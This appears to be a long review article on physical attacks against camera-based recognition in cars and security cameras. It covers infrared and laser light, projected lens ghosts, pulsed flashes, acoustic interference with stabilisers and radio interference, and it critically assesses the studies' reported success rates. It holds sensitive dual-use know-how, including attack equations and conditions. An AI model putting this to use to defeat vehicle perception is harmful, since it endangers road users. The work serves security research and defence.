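With the LEDs on, the classifier ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in at least 99.7 per cent of frames at every distance. The two main classifiers misread the speed-limit sign in 2 to 17 per cent of frames at 5 metres, depending on the classifier and the pattern, and in 41 to 100 per cent at 10 metres or more. A car approaching this sign might therefore read it correctly at the last moment. In the dark, with car headlights on the sign, the rates at 5 metres rose to between 27 and 100 per cent.

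The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", which in Germany is an empty white disc with a red rim. The infrared light bleaches the middle of the speed-limit sign, making it look roughly the same. This probably explains much of the effect and suggests that the attacker has little control over which wrong answer the classifier gives. Position still matters, because when the researchers moved the display to the edge of the stop sign, the same classifiers misread at most about 5 per cent of frames at 5 and 10 metres.

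Kühr and colleagues also tested their recordings on other models. YOLO11, an object detector from 2024, never failed on the stop sign at 5 metres but failed in every frame at 15 and 20 metres. Faster R-CNN, though much older, was more robust and failed only against one pattern at 20 metres.

The driving test used a camera in a real car and a smaller display attached to the speed-limit sign in an indoor car park. The car started 30 metres away and drove at up to 10 kilometres an hour. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23 and 98 per cent of frames. The paper doesn't report how long the wrong answers lasted. At 98 per cent, most of the errors must have come in long stretches of consecutive frames, but at 23 per cent they may have been scattered.

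### Which car cameras record infrared

Kühr and colleagues filmed the display using the same type of sensor, with and without an infrared-cut filter. The two main classifiers misread every frame filmed without the filter but read every frame correctly when it was fitted, as the display did not appear in the picture. The risk from infrared attacks on the road therefore depends largely on how many cars have cameras without the filter.

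One reason makers leave out the infrared filter is to improve the camera's vision in low light. Kühr and colleagues point out that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras for night vision, and that the car industry is studying them for use in bad weather. But a car may use a different camera to read signs.

Kühr and colleagues add little evidence about ordinary car cameras. They rely on *I Can See the Light* and *Invisible Reflections* for the claim that autonomous vehicles can perceive infrared, and their own sensor came in a general-purpose embedded camera module, which they consider comparable to automotive sensors. The Tesla Model 3 is therefore still the only production car identified, and later versions may have different cameras. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the cameras in current cars.

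### Hiding movement with infrared

You, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, attacked software that measures movement. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each point in a picture has moved since the previous frame. It relies on the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. For movement in one direction, this gives

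Iₓ · Δx + Iₜ = 0

Here Iₓ is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, Δx is the movement in pixels, and Iₜ is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel. Suppose an object's brightness increases by 10 units per pixel from left to right, and the object moves 2 pixels to the right. A fixed pixel on it then becomes 20 units darker, and the equation gives the correct movement, since 10 × 2 − 20 = 0. If infrared LEDs on the object add 20 units between the two frames, Iₜ is zero and so is the calculated movement. Neural networks learn to estimate movement from examples instead of solving this equation, but changing brightness can cause similar errors.

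You et al. proposed the attack for cars and burglars, but tested it on a plastic plate that moved along a track in a dark box. The camera was 30 to 120 centimetres away, and the plate moved at no more than 33 centimetres a second, or 1.2 kilometres an hour. They tested the attack against two networks, PWC-Net from 2018 and RAFT from 2020.

The paper reports scores instead of success rates. Its "invisibility" score is meant to reach 1 when the network detects no movement anywhere in the picture. RAFT scored 0.81 to 0.90 without an attack and 0.91 to 0.94 under attack. The scores were probably high even without an attack because the background was still. The attack reduced the detected movement, but the results don't show how often a tracking system would lose a car or a person.

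### Daylight, range and aim

The papers seem to disagree about whether light attacks work in daylight and at a distance, but they tested different things under different conditions.

| Attack | Lighting and exposure | Distance | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser at the lens (Yan and colleagues) | Long exposures make the stripe too tall | 40 to 80 m from attacker to car | By hand, at a moving camera |
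| Coloured stripes on a sign (Guo and colleagues) | Partly cloudy day; exposures under about 1/500 s | 10 to 32 m from car to sign | Fixed lamp, with the car's distance measured continuously |
| Spinning infrared LEDs (Kühr and colleagues) | Indoors or in the dark; exposure of at least one turn | Up to 30 m from car to sign | Fixed to the sign |

GhostStripe needs a short camera exposure, while the spinning display needs a long one. In a laboratory model of the road, GhostStripe's targeted attack failed at every distance when the exposure was as long as 1/250 of a second, because the stripes blurred together. Car cameras normally use short exposures by day to avoid motion blur and longer ones at night, so the same camera might be vulnerable to GhostStripe at noon and to the spinning display after dark.

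Daylight also limits GhostStripe, since the lamp has to compete with it. Guo and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the surroundings got brighter. It succeeded on a partly cloudy day, but they advise against expecting it to work in direct sunlight, which can exceed 100,000 lux on the sign. A stronger lamp would help, but it would also be easier to notice.

The distances in the table are not comparable either. A laser beam stays narrow and can reach a lens from far away, while stripes on a sign become too small and faint for the camera as the car gets farther away. In the roadside test by Yan and colleagues, the beam usually stayed on the camera, but not steadily enough to change the recognised colour in most runs. In their stationary tests, the attack worked mainly within 45 degrees of the direction the camera faced, which restricts where the attacker can stand.

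### From misread frames to a changed decision

Among studies of timed visible-light attacks, Yan and colleagues came closest to testing a driving decision. They replayed their best recognition results as the colours of a virtual traffic light in a driving simulator. The Apollo driving software began to brake or move off less than half a second after the colour changed. In some runs the simulated car crossed on red and collided with other traffic, and in others it stopped in the middle of the junction.

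The simulation shows how Apollo responds to a wrong colour that lasts long enough. It doesn't show how often the laser would cause a crash, because the researchers used their best results and the virtual light itself changed colour. A real car might also detect other vehicles crossing in front of it, or check the light's colour with a second camera.

Guo and colleagues did not test driving decisions because, they explain, the publicly available driving programs they knew of respond to traffic lights but not to signs read from the camera. Kühr and colleagues chose to leave out this step, arguing that the response would vary between manufacturers. That is a fair reason to study the classifier separately, but the danger to traffic remains unmeasured. For example, a car might ignore a "no vehicles" sign that its map doesn't contain.

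In all three sets of driving trials, the car only carried the researchers' camera. The researchers fed the frames to software they had chosen, and the car's own driving system was not involved. Yan and colleagues write that they could not find any production self-driving vehicles to test. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and recognition software of autonomous vehicles and lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

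Wang, Yao and colleagues are an exception because they tested a complete commercial car, the Tesla Model 3, and a company's self-driving platform. Their main claims are about false objects in the car's view and errors in its estimated position, both of which could affect how it drives. Domeke and colleagues also attacked a working driver-assistance system, OpenPilot, with pulsed light, but in a stationary test.

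A more conclusive trial would have a production car drive itself towards a real junction on a closed track, using its own cameras and software, and record whether it stopped. Nobody seems to have published one for the laser stripe, GhostStripe or the spinning infrared display.

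## Tests on commercial cameras and reports of real use

In the road trials, the researchers usually chose both the camera and the software. Tests on commercial products show how cameras that people own react to the light.

### Dazzling driver-assistance cameras

For *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues aimed several lamps and a laser pointer at the Mobileye C2-270, a camera that sits behind a car's windscreen and warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles ahead.

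The researchers placed the lamps 0.5 to 2 metres away, in darkness and in a room lit at 250 lux. They counted how many pixels had each of 256 shades of grey, with and without the added light, and calculated the correlation between the two counts. A correlation of 1 means the mix of shades hasn't changed, and a value near 0 means it has changed almost completely. The correlation doesn't measure whether the important parts of the picture are still readable.

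An array of infrared LEDs at 2 metres reduced the correlation to 0.07 in the dark, but only to 0.99 in the lit room. The laser pointer reduced it to 0.15, and according to the paper neither distance nor room light made a difference. But the laser is hard to aim, because its beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre and the lens was about 5 millimetres across. An LED array is easier to aim, but its light spreads out, so an array that dazzles a camera at 2 metres would have to be 100 times as bright to do the same at 20 metres.

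In a second experiment, Petit and colleagues switched each light on suddenly and measured how long the picture took to recover. The camera took between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds to adapt to a white LED, but it never adapted to the laser. A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in 1.7 seconds.

The results for infrared LEDs, up to 6 seconds, look worse than those for white light but are harder to interpret. In the one run that the paper describes in detail, the picture was unusable for 5.3 seconds, mostly because the researchers left the lamp on for about 5 seconds. The camera recovered 0.3 seconds after the lamp went off.

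To test how dazzling affected the warnings, Petit and colleagues played dashboard-camera footage to the Mobileye on an iPad and simulated a speed of 130 kilometres an hour. The system normally detected the vehicle ahead, but its display went blank when the laser was on. This is direct evidence that dazzling can disable a commercial warning system, although the test used video and did not require aiming a laser at a moving car. They expected similar results outdoors but had not tested this.

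*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, reported similar bench tests. A laser pointed at a car camera blinded it for about 3 seconds, and a beam moved unsteadily to imitate a hand-held laser also made the picture unusable. At less than half a metre, a few seconds of laser light permanently damaged the camera's sensor. The talk also covered attacks on a Tesla Model S, but those jammed its ultrasonic sensors and radar.

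Infrared LEDs had no effect on the camera in the DEF CON tests, probably because it had an infrared-cut filter. The Mobileye C2-270 clearly recorded infrared, and KAIST's lecture slides *Self driving Perception* mention an unpublished test in which an infrared laser blinded another Mobileye model. A result for one car camera therefore may not hold for another.

### A false object from inside the lens

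*GhostImage* examines how to add information to a picture rather than remove it, as dazzling does. The first problem to solve was the projector's position. A projector aimed at a camera appears in the picture where it stands, so to cover a road sign with a false pattern, it would have to stand in front of the sign and block it.

Ghosts, the reflections between a lens's glass surfaces, get around this because they appear away from the light that causes them. The researchers moved a torch around in front of a camera and found that each ghost stayed on a straight line with the light and the centre of the picture:

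G = O − (A − O) / r

Here A is the position of the light in the picture, O is the centre, G is the position of the ghost, and r is a constant for that ghost. If r is 2 and the light is 400 pixels to the right of the centre, the ghost appears 200 pixels to the left of the centre. A projector on one side of the road can therefore cover a sign on the other side with a ghost, and the projector may even be outside the camera's view.

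A ghost is normally a plain patch of colour, but a projector sends out many colours at once, so its ghost contains a small, coarse image. The projected picture spreads out with distance, so fewer of the projector's pixels enter a lens that is farther away.

In the first experiment, the attacker knew the type of camera but not the classifier. The researchers shrank pictures of road signs to fit the ghost and projected them at a camera designed for self-driving cars. The classifier was able to recognize eight types of American road sign, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's output was the intended sign.

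| Distance | Pattern size in projector pixels | Creating a sign | Altering a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

Random guessing among eight signs would give the intended answer 12.5 per cent of the time, so the attack had practically stopped working at 4 metres. Part of this drop may come from the choice of patterns. By the paper's formula, doubling the distance halves the number of pixels along each side, so a 32 by 32 pattern at 1 metre should shrink to 8 by 8 at 4 metres. The researchers used 4 by 4.

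When they added the patterns directly to image files, the success rate for creating a sign at the 1-metre resolution was 98 per cent. Distortion between the projector and the finished picture therefore caused most of the failures at close range. They modelled this distortion as

y = γ · (g + x), with γ = I_env / (I + I_env)

where x is the real scene, g is the ghost with its colours distorted by the projector and camera, and y is the finished picture. I is the projector's light at the camera and I_env is the light from the surroundings. The factor γ describes automatic exposure. If the projector is as bright as the surroundings, γ is one half, and the camera shows the real scene at half its normal brightness.

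The researchers then assumed an attacker who also had a copy of the classifier and could compute the best pattern with this model. The success rate for creating a sign at 1 metre rose to 100 per cent. On a second camera, for which they had not adjusted the model, the rate was 75 per cent at 1 metre and 12.5 per cent at 4 metres, the latter again no better than guessing.

In an outdoor test, the camera sat on the bonnet of a car near a stop sign, with the projector on the kerb about 4 metres away. The attack failed completely at noon. It made the system misread the stop sign as the intended wrong sign in 51 per cent of attempts at dusk and 42.9 per cent at night. At both times, it always worked when the intended sign was one of three, including "yield". The night figure matches three-sevenths, which would fit an attack that always worked for three of the seven possible wrong signs and never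 for the other four.

The researchers left the problem of following a moving camera to earlier work on tracking. The ghost must cover the sign almost completely, so an attacker with poor aim would affect only occasional frames on a moving car. The researchers also assumed that the detector would crop the area containing the ghost and pass it to the classifier.

### Whose software made the mistake

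*GhostImage* also reports an attack on an indoor security camera made by Ring. The researchers showed the camera six photographs on a monitor and projected ten patterns onto each from a metre away. Every attempt succeeded, counting any wrong answer from the classifier as a success.

The researchers classified the images with Inception V3, a general-purpose network, rather than Ring's own alarm software. Inception V3 has no class for "person", so the photographs showed things people wear, such as sunglasses and a sweatshirt. The attack counted as a success if the network gave any of hundreds of wrong answers. In a simulation with the same network, a ghost of a single colour caused a mistake in half the cases. The Ring result shows that projected light gets through this camera's lens and processing, but not that a burglar could use it to avoid setting off the alarm.

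*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) tested a product's own recognition software. A drone carrying a small projector displayed a false traffic sign on a building near a passing car, and the car's Mobileye 630 PRO notified the driver of the sign. People nearby could also have seen the sign, because it was projected onto the building instead of into the camera's lens.

### Contradictory exposures

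Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack targets HDR fusion. The attacker points a flashing light at the camera and doesn't need access to it or knowledge of its software.

Because the camera takes its long and short exposures one after the other, a flash adds light only to an exposure that is in progress. The light added to exposure b is

Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt, from the start to the end of exposure b

where E is the strength of the light reaching the camera, and p(t) is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off. In words, the added light is the lamp's strength multiplied by the time for which it was on during that exposure.

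A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, so all the exposures still give the same estimate of the scene's brightness. Pulses break this proportion. Suppose a pixel receives 5 units of light per millisecond. A 1-millisecond exposure records 5 units and a 20-millisecond exposure records 100, and dividing each by its length gives 5 both times. If a 2-millisecond pulse adds 30 units per millisecond during the long exposure only, that exposure records 160 units, or 8 per millisecond, while the short one still gives 5.

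One common fusion method takes a weighted average of these estimates:

Ê = Σ w_b (I_b / T_b) / Σ w_b

Here I_b is the light recorded in exposure b, T_b is the exposure's length and w_b is its weight. With equal weights, the camera estimates 6.5 instead of 5. If this happens across the picture, the camera treats the scene as brighter than it is, and a later step that fits the brightness range to the display may darken everything. The picture can also come out dark if the pulse saturates the long exposure, because the camera may then discard that exposure and rely on a short one that is too dark to show the shadows.

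Both explanations are plausible, but Domeke and colleagues could not look inside commercial cameras to check them. They compared the finished pictures instead.

### How the cameras responded

The researchers placed seven cameras, one at a time, 2 metres from the lamp in a dim room. They filmed the room without the lamp, under steady light, under flashes at random intervals, and under FLASH. They matched the steady light to FLASH in measured brightness, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the pulses from that of a bright lamp. The random flashes help show whether the timing matters.

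A frame counted as severely darkened if it was at least 50 per cent darker than the matching frame in the comparison video, and as extremely darkened if it was at least 80 per cent darker.

| Camera | Severe, against steady light | Extreme, against steady light | Severe, against random flashes | Extreme, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
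| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera and Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results differed greatly between cameras. The Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera mostly produced brighter pictures under FLASH than under steady light. The onn camera's overall brightness hardly changed, but the contrast between the target and its background fell by about half. Even on the iPhone, the median frame was about three times as bright as under steady light, but half the frames were extremely dark, so the picture must have switched between too bright and almost black.

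The HQ Camera result is the hardest to reconcile with the paper's explanation, HDR fusion, because the camera ran without HDR and more than a quarter of its frames were still severely darkened. Something else, perhaps automatic exposure reacting to the flashes, can evidently darken a picture too. Extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze, so HDR fusion may still explain the worst cases, but the cameras also differ in their sensors and processing. A stronger test would be to film the same scene with one camera, with HDR on and then off. The paper reports no such comparison.

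The tests also used only one video for each camera and condition. The hundreds of frames in each video come from the same few seconds under the same lighting, so the percentages don't show how much the results would vary between repeated tests.

### What "darkening" means on the Wyze camera

In a dark room with no lamp on, the Wyze camera's picture had a median brightness of 11.2 on the paper's scale. The median rose to 68.2 under steady light and 81.5 under random flashes, and fell to 9.0 under FLASH, only about 20 per cent below the unlit level. Most of the difference between FLASH and the other two kinds of light therefore arose because those lights brightened the picture.

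A frame 80 per cent darker than 68.2 has a brightness of 13.6. By that standard, an ordinary picture of the unlit room would also count as extremely darkened. The medians are also hard to reconcile with the paper's median frame-by-frame reduction of 42.6 per cent, because a brightness of 9.0 is 87 per cent below 68.2. The brightness under steady light may have varied considerably during the recording.

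The Wyze camera's own behaviour is more convincing evidence. The camera switches on a spotlight or its infrared light when it classifies a scene as too dark. It did this in all 10 trials with FLASH, but in none of the 10 with steady light or the 10 with random flashes. The timing of the flashes therefore made the camera respond as if the scene were dark, even with a bright lamp pointed at the lens. The paper gives no count for the unlit room, where the camera might also have switched on a light.

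### Daylight and a parked car

Even dim surrounding light greatly weakens the attack. In complete darkness, FLASH raised the median brightness of the iPhone's image by about 60 units compared with the same scene without the lamp. At 27 lux, which is dimmer than most living rooms in the evening, it lowered the median by about 6 units. In the researchers' simulation, the attack changed brightness in daylight by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest distance. At night the simulated effect was strong but dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

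The driver-assistance test used a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs the open-source program OpenPilot. The researchers parked the car outdoors and, to favour the attack, placed the lamp 3 metres straight ahead of the camera. The attack severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23 of 100 frames. In the worst frame, the measure of how clearly the cone stood out from its background fell by 90.8 per cent. But in the median frame, that area was more than three times as bright as normal. The attack never severely darkened the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, where the main problem was glare.

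OpenPilot's display also changed. It showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked one when an object was ahead, but under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues do not say which part of the program failed, because they could see only the display.

The comma 3X test compared FLASH only with the lamp switched off. Any bright lamp 3 metres in front of a camera causes glare, so a steady one might also have removed the path from the display. The seven-camera test included a comparison with a steady lamp, but the driving test, which is closer to a real danger, did not.

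### Use outside research

These product tests did not cover whether anyone has used such an attack outside research, so they are not evidence for or against criminal use. Finding out would require checking police and accident records, and any reports that protesters have pointed lasers at surveillance cameras.

The test reports give a few hints about the market for such devices. Petit and colleagues cite a commercial supplier of "dazzlers", powerful lasers with an adjustable beam that could hit several camera lenses at once. They also write that lidar jammers are widely available, partly on the black market, because speed measurement relies on lidar, but they give no source for this claim. Jammers that disrupt speed measurements don't put false content into a camera's picture, and neither do the infrared-blocking glasses already on sale.

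Domeke and colleagues think existing US statutes probably cover deliberate interference with a car's cameras. Federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for wilfully disabling or tampering with a vehicle in a way that endangers life, and California bans pointing a laser into a moving vehicle to harass someone. They list no prosecutions under these statutes.

Investigators might also struggle to recognise an attack, because ordinary lights can cause similar faults. Flicker from LED lamps can disturb HDR fusion, and oncoming headlights can make a camera reduce its exposure until a pedestrian disappears into the background. A few seconds of dark or washed-out video would not be enough to prove an attack.

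## Attacks that use sound or radio waves, including Poltergeist

Sound and radio waves can also make a camera produce a false picture, without adding any light. Sound can falsify the motion-sensor readings that the camera's stabiliser acts on, and radio waves can falsify the voltages that carry each picture along a wire from the image sensor to the processor. As in a light-injection attack, the software treats the false picture as genuine.

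### How sound blurs a picture

The accelerometer and gyroscope in a stabiliser each contain a tiny mass on springs. When the camera moves, the mass shifts, and a circuit turns the shift into a reading. The mass has a natural frequency, usually too high for people to hear. Sound at that frequency makes the mass vibrate even when the camera is still. Ji and colleagues found that speech, white noise and other tones at the same volume had almost no effect on the readings.

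A vibrating mass swings equally far in both directions, so readings taken throughout its swing average to zero. But the sensor measures the mass only at fixed intervals. If every measurement falls at the same point in the swing, the sensor reports a steady movement, much as a turning wheel can seem to stand still in a film. Earlier researchers had used this effect to control a motion sensor's output for several seconds.

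In Poltergeist, the stabiliser corrects for this false movement by shifting the picture while the camera is still collecting light. The shift blurs objects and changes their outlines and colours, so the object detector makes mistakes. The car's own movement doesn't prevent this, because the sensor adds the real and false movements together. The stabiliser corrects the real part properly, but its correction for the false part still blurs the picture.

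### How much blur a false reading causes

Ji and colleagues calculate the blur from four false readings. Three are accelerations (sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the scene), and the fourth is roll, a rotation around the direction in which the camera points. A false sideways or vertical acceleration a shifts the picture by

L = f · a · T² / 2u

where f is the focal length in pixels, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. A false roll of ω radians per second turns the picture through an angle of

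β = ωT

so a pixel at distance r from the centre of rotation moves by ωTr.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away and an exposure of 1/30 of a second, a false acceleration of 2 metres per second squared shifts the picture by only about 0.1 pixels. In the same exposure, a false roll of 1 radian per second turns the picture by 1.9 degrees, which moves a point 500 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels. Roll has a much larger effect because the false rotation is at full speed throughout the exposure, while a false acceleration has to build up speed from zero. Distance also reduces the effect of acceleration but not of roll.

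The attack limits the false readings to what sound can produce, but the paper gives these limits only as symbols. Its sample pictures give some idea of scale. One is rotated by 3 degrees, which in the example would take a false roll of about 1.6 radians per second, about three times the 0.5 that Ji and colleagues produced when they tested the attack's range. Another has a diagonal blur of 15 pixels, which would take a combined sideways and vertical false acceleration of 270 metres per second squared. That is about 27 times gravity and more than phone accelerometers can typically register.

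Strong blur is therefore more likely to come from roll, at least for distant objects. But the formula for acceleration may understate the effect, because it assumes that each exposure starts with no false speed left over from the last one. The model also leaves out the other rotations, tilting up or down and turning left or right, because they would bring in parts of the scene from outside the picture. By ordinary camera geometry, a false reading of 1 radian per second for either rotation would shift the whole picture by about 33 pixels.

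Short exposures weaken the attack. At 1/500 of a second, the same false roll moves the outer pixel by 1 pixel instead of 17.

### Searching for a useful blur

The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, only which objects it reports and how confident it is. A program simulates different blurs on a clear picture of the scene and searches for the four readings that cause the desired mistake. To hide an object, it minimises

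w₁ · S_B · S_C + w₂ · ‖Δ‖

S_B is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, and S_C is its confidence in the object's class. The detector reports the object only if their product is above a threshold. Δ is the change to the picture, and the weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two aims. The second term favours weaker blur, which is easier to produce with sound.

To create an object, the program looks for a confident detection of the chosen class that overlaps as little as possible with real objects. To alter one, it looks for a detection of the wrong class where the real object is.

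The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which updates a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the four readings after each trial, then tries values where the estimate is promising or still very uncertain. Four values are much easier to search than the 21 in *Invisible Mask*, but they give the attacker fewer ways to change the picture.

### Simulated and live results

In simulation, Ji and colleagues blurred 200 pictures from each of two public driving datasets and tested them on YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Apollo's own detector. Attempts to hide objects succeeded every time. The live test used a Samsung S20 phone with a stabiliser, mounted in a car driving through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. The speaker was also in the car, about 10 centimetres from the phone.

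In each of four places, the researchers took a clear picture, computed three blurs (one each to hide, create and alter an object), and recorded a five-second video for each blur while playing the sound. They ran the 12 videos, 1,800 frames in total, through Faster R-CNN.

| Task | Simulated, any of a group of classes | Simulated on Faster R-CNN, one chosen class | Live on Faster R-CNN, one chosen class |
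|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Not applicable | 100% for each type of object | 98.3% |
| Creating | 87.9% | 37.9% and 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Altering | 95.1% | 20.5% and 30.6% | 43.1% |

The two figures in the middle column are for the two picture collections. The averages of 87.9 and 95.1 per cent are for "scenario-targeted" attacks. Creating succeeded if the detector reported any of six kinds of object that matter on the road, such as a person or a car. Altering succeeded if, for example, a car became anything outside that group. The paper's summary attributes both averages to all five detectors, but they match the results for the four academic detectors without Apollo. Altering succeeded less often against Apollo, in 67 and 73 per cent of cases, even when any wrong class counted as a success.

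The success rate for creating objects fell from 87.9 per cent in simulation to 43.7 per cent in the car, mainly because the live test required one particular class. The live rates are no lower than the simulated rates for a chosen class, and the rate for altering objects is higher. This doesn't show that the attack works better in a real car, because the researchers chose one goal for each place and may have picked goals that suited the scene. They also counted frames within a video, so one long-lasting mistake could produce a high score.

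The individual results varied widely. The detector reported a nonexistent bus at a crossroads in 75.7 per cent of frames but a nonexistent truck in a city lane in only 17.1 per cent. It misclassified a car as a bus in 81.4 per cent and a traffic light as a person in 15 per cent. The car's movement may explain part of the variation. Ji and colleagues computed each blur for a single picture, but the car travelled about 28 to 42 metres in five seconds. Real stabilisers are also more complicated than the simulated one, which corrected every false movement perfectly.

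Creating a chosen object was hard even in simulation, with average success rates from 16.6 to 46.2 per cent. The blur can only mix colours and shapes that are already in the scene. It produced a false car in 57.5 to 90.5 per cent of pictures, probably because many smeared shapes on a road look roughly like one. A stop sign needs a particular colour and outline, and the blur produced one in 0.5 to 16.5 per cent of pictures. Apollo had the highest average, which Ji and colleagues explain by noting that it doesn't detect stop signs or traffic lights, so these harder objects are left out of its average.

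*There are ghosts in your machine*, a Northeastern University article about Poltergeist co-inventor Kevin Fu, says the attack can conjure up people, stop signs or whatever the attacker wants. The simulation results contradict this for stop signs, and the live test did not include an attempt to create one. The article also presents the attack as a way to make self-driving cars hallucinate, but Ji and colleagues did not test any car's built-in camera. They write that it is unclear which current products are at risk.

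Later papers also report very different success rates for Poltergeist. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly 100 per cent, while *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* gives "up to 46.2%". The first figure fits the rate for hiding any object, and the second fits the rate for creating a chosen object in the simulation.

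The detectors in the Poltergeist tests are also out of date. Nobody seems to have published a live repeat of the stabiliser attack on a detector released in 2025 or later.

### Lane markings and audible sound

The journal version of the work, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023, in print 2024), adds tests on UFLD and LaneAF, two programs that detect lane markings. The direction of the false movement probably matters more for lane markings than for a car or a person, because blur across a thin white line spreads it into the dark road on both sides, while blur along the line hardly changes it.

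Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues tried much lower frequencies, up to 200 hertz, because high-pitched sound fades quickly in air. Their webcam had no stabiliser. The sound made the camera itself vibrate, and they think its light, loosely held focusing lens made it sensitive. They filmed each of 100 photographs on a monitor for three seconds at a time, with and without sound, then analysed the videos with YOLO11.

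In two narrow frequency bands, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 per cent and the average confidence by more than 7 per cent. At most other frequencies the confidence hardly changed. This supports the idea that the camera's parts resonate, although the speaker may also have shaken more at some frequencies than at others.

The detection rate here is the share of reported objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, so it doesn't directly count objects the software missed altogether. The examples include missed bowls and a traffic light that the software labelled as a person, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind of error occurred.

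The test also does not show that the attack works at long range, because the researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker. Vibration could pass straight into the camera without travelling through air. A speaker several metres away would shake the camera much more weakly, and people nearby might hear it.

### Adding charge to a CCD sensor

Radio waves can alter a picture inside a camera's electronics because metal tracks and wires act as small aerials. CCD image sensors are especially exposed. A CCD moves the charge that light has produced in its pixels, one after another, to a single measuring circuit. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) showed in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* that radio waves can add to the charge on the way. Most cameras in phones and cars instead have CMOS sensors, where each pixel has its own circuit to measure the charge.

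The brightness of a pixel becomes

Y = α(C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge from light, C_m is the contribution from the radio signal and α is the amplification. If α is 2, a pixel with a charge of 50 should have a brightness of 100. A false contribution of 20 raises it to 140. The attacker can make a pixel brighter but not darker, and can't change one that is already at full brightness. In dim light the camera increases α, which amplifies the false signal along with the real one.

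Because the CCD measures its pixels one after another, a signal that changes fast enough can in principle give each pixel a different brightness. An attacker using light from a distance would have to project an image into the lens to do this, because all the pixels collect light at the same time.

Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the camera's output and so doesn't know when the camera starts reading each frame. If the signal starts halfway through a frame, the top half of the intended pattern appears in the bottom half of that frame and the rest appears in the next one. Smaller timing errors smear the pattern across neighbouring pixels and give it the wrong colours.

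For this reason, the researchers' practical test disrupted automatic barcode reading, where a damaged pattern is enough to cause a failure, instead of trying to insert a recognisable object. They also tried the attack on two CMOS sensors to check whether the CCD's design was responsible.

CCDs are still used in astronomy, microscopy, factories and military surveillance, so these results matter more in those fields than for ordinary cameras. A later attack, *GhostShot* (2025), also targeted CCD cameras. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* reports that one measure of recognition accuracy fell by up to 71 per cent in its tests, which used sensors without their housings. Removing the housing makes it easier for radio energy to reach the sensor.

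### Lost rows and purple stripes

In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used radio interference to attack CMOS cameras at a later stage, when the picture travels from the sensor to the image processor. The sensor sends the picture row by row, with a check code for detecting errors. On the Raspberry Pi computer that they examined in detail, the receiver discards a damaged row and writes the next row in its place. In one test, the data for a 480-row picture was about four rows short.

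Losing a single row of pixels can change the colour of everything below it. In the Bayer pattern, rows of green and blue pixels alternate with rows of green and red ones. If a row is missing, the processor reads the green pixels below it as red or blue, and the red and blue pixels as green.

For example, a patch of grass might have values of 60 for red, 140 for green and 50 for blue. After the swap, red and blue are both about 140 and green is about 55, so the grass looks purple. Grey areas stay grey because their three values are equal. Losing a second row further down restores the correct order, which leaves a purple stripe between the two lost rows.

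The missing rows also leave the picture too short. The processor doesn't clear its memory between frames, so the bottom of the new picture may contain rows from an earlier one. If the interference also destroys the marker at the end of a frame, the picture can contain part of the next frame instead. This is hard to notice when only a few rows are missing.

Unlike Köhler and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues could control where the stripe appeared. An antenna near the camera picked up faint radio emissions from the camera's data line, which revealed when each frame started. They produced stripes in all eight cameras they tested, including dashboard cameras, a home security camera, a phone and three open electronics kits.

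The paper gives an attack range of up to 30 centimetres, but most of the cameras reacted only at much shorter distances. A face-recognition entry terminal had to be within 1.5 centimetres of the antenna, and a Raspberry Pi camera within 8.2 centimetres. The researchers therefore assume that the attacker can place a device on or near an unattended camera.

To test object detectors, the researchers displayed 100 street pictures on a monitor and filmed them with three cameras while adding one stripe. The attack succeeded in 82.7 per cent of cases against YOLOv3 and 98.5 per cent against Faster R-CNN, with YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 in between. The success rate averaged 77.2 per cent for hiding objects, 60 per cent for creating them and 27.8 per cent for altering them. In a similar test with pictures of people, the highest success rate against two face detectors was 80.4 per cent.

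These rates are high partly because one error anywhere in a picture counted as a success. In the Poltergeist simulation, Faster R-CNN found nearly six relevant objects per picture in the same collection of street scenes. If a stripe had an independent 20 per cent chance of hiding each of six objects, at least one would disappear in 74 per cent of pictures. An attacker who wants to hide one particular pedestrian would succeed much less often.

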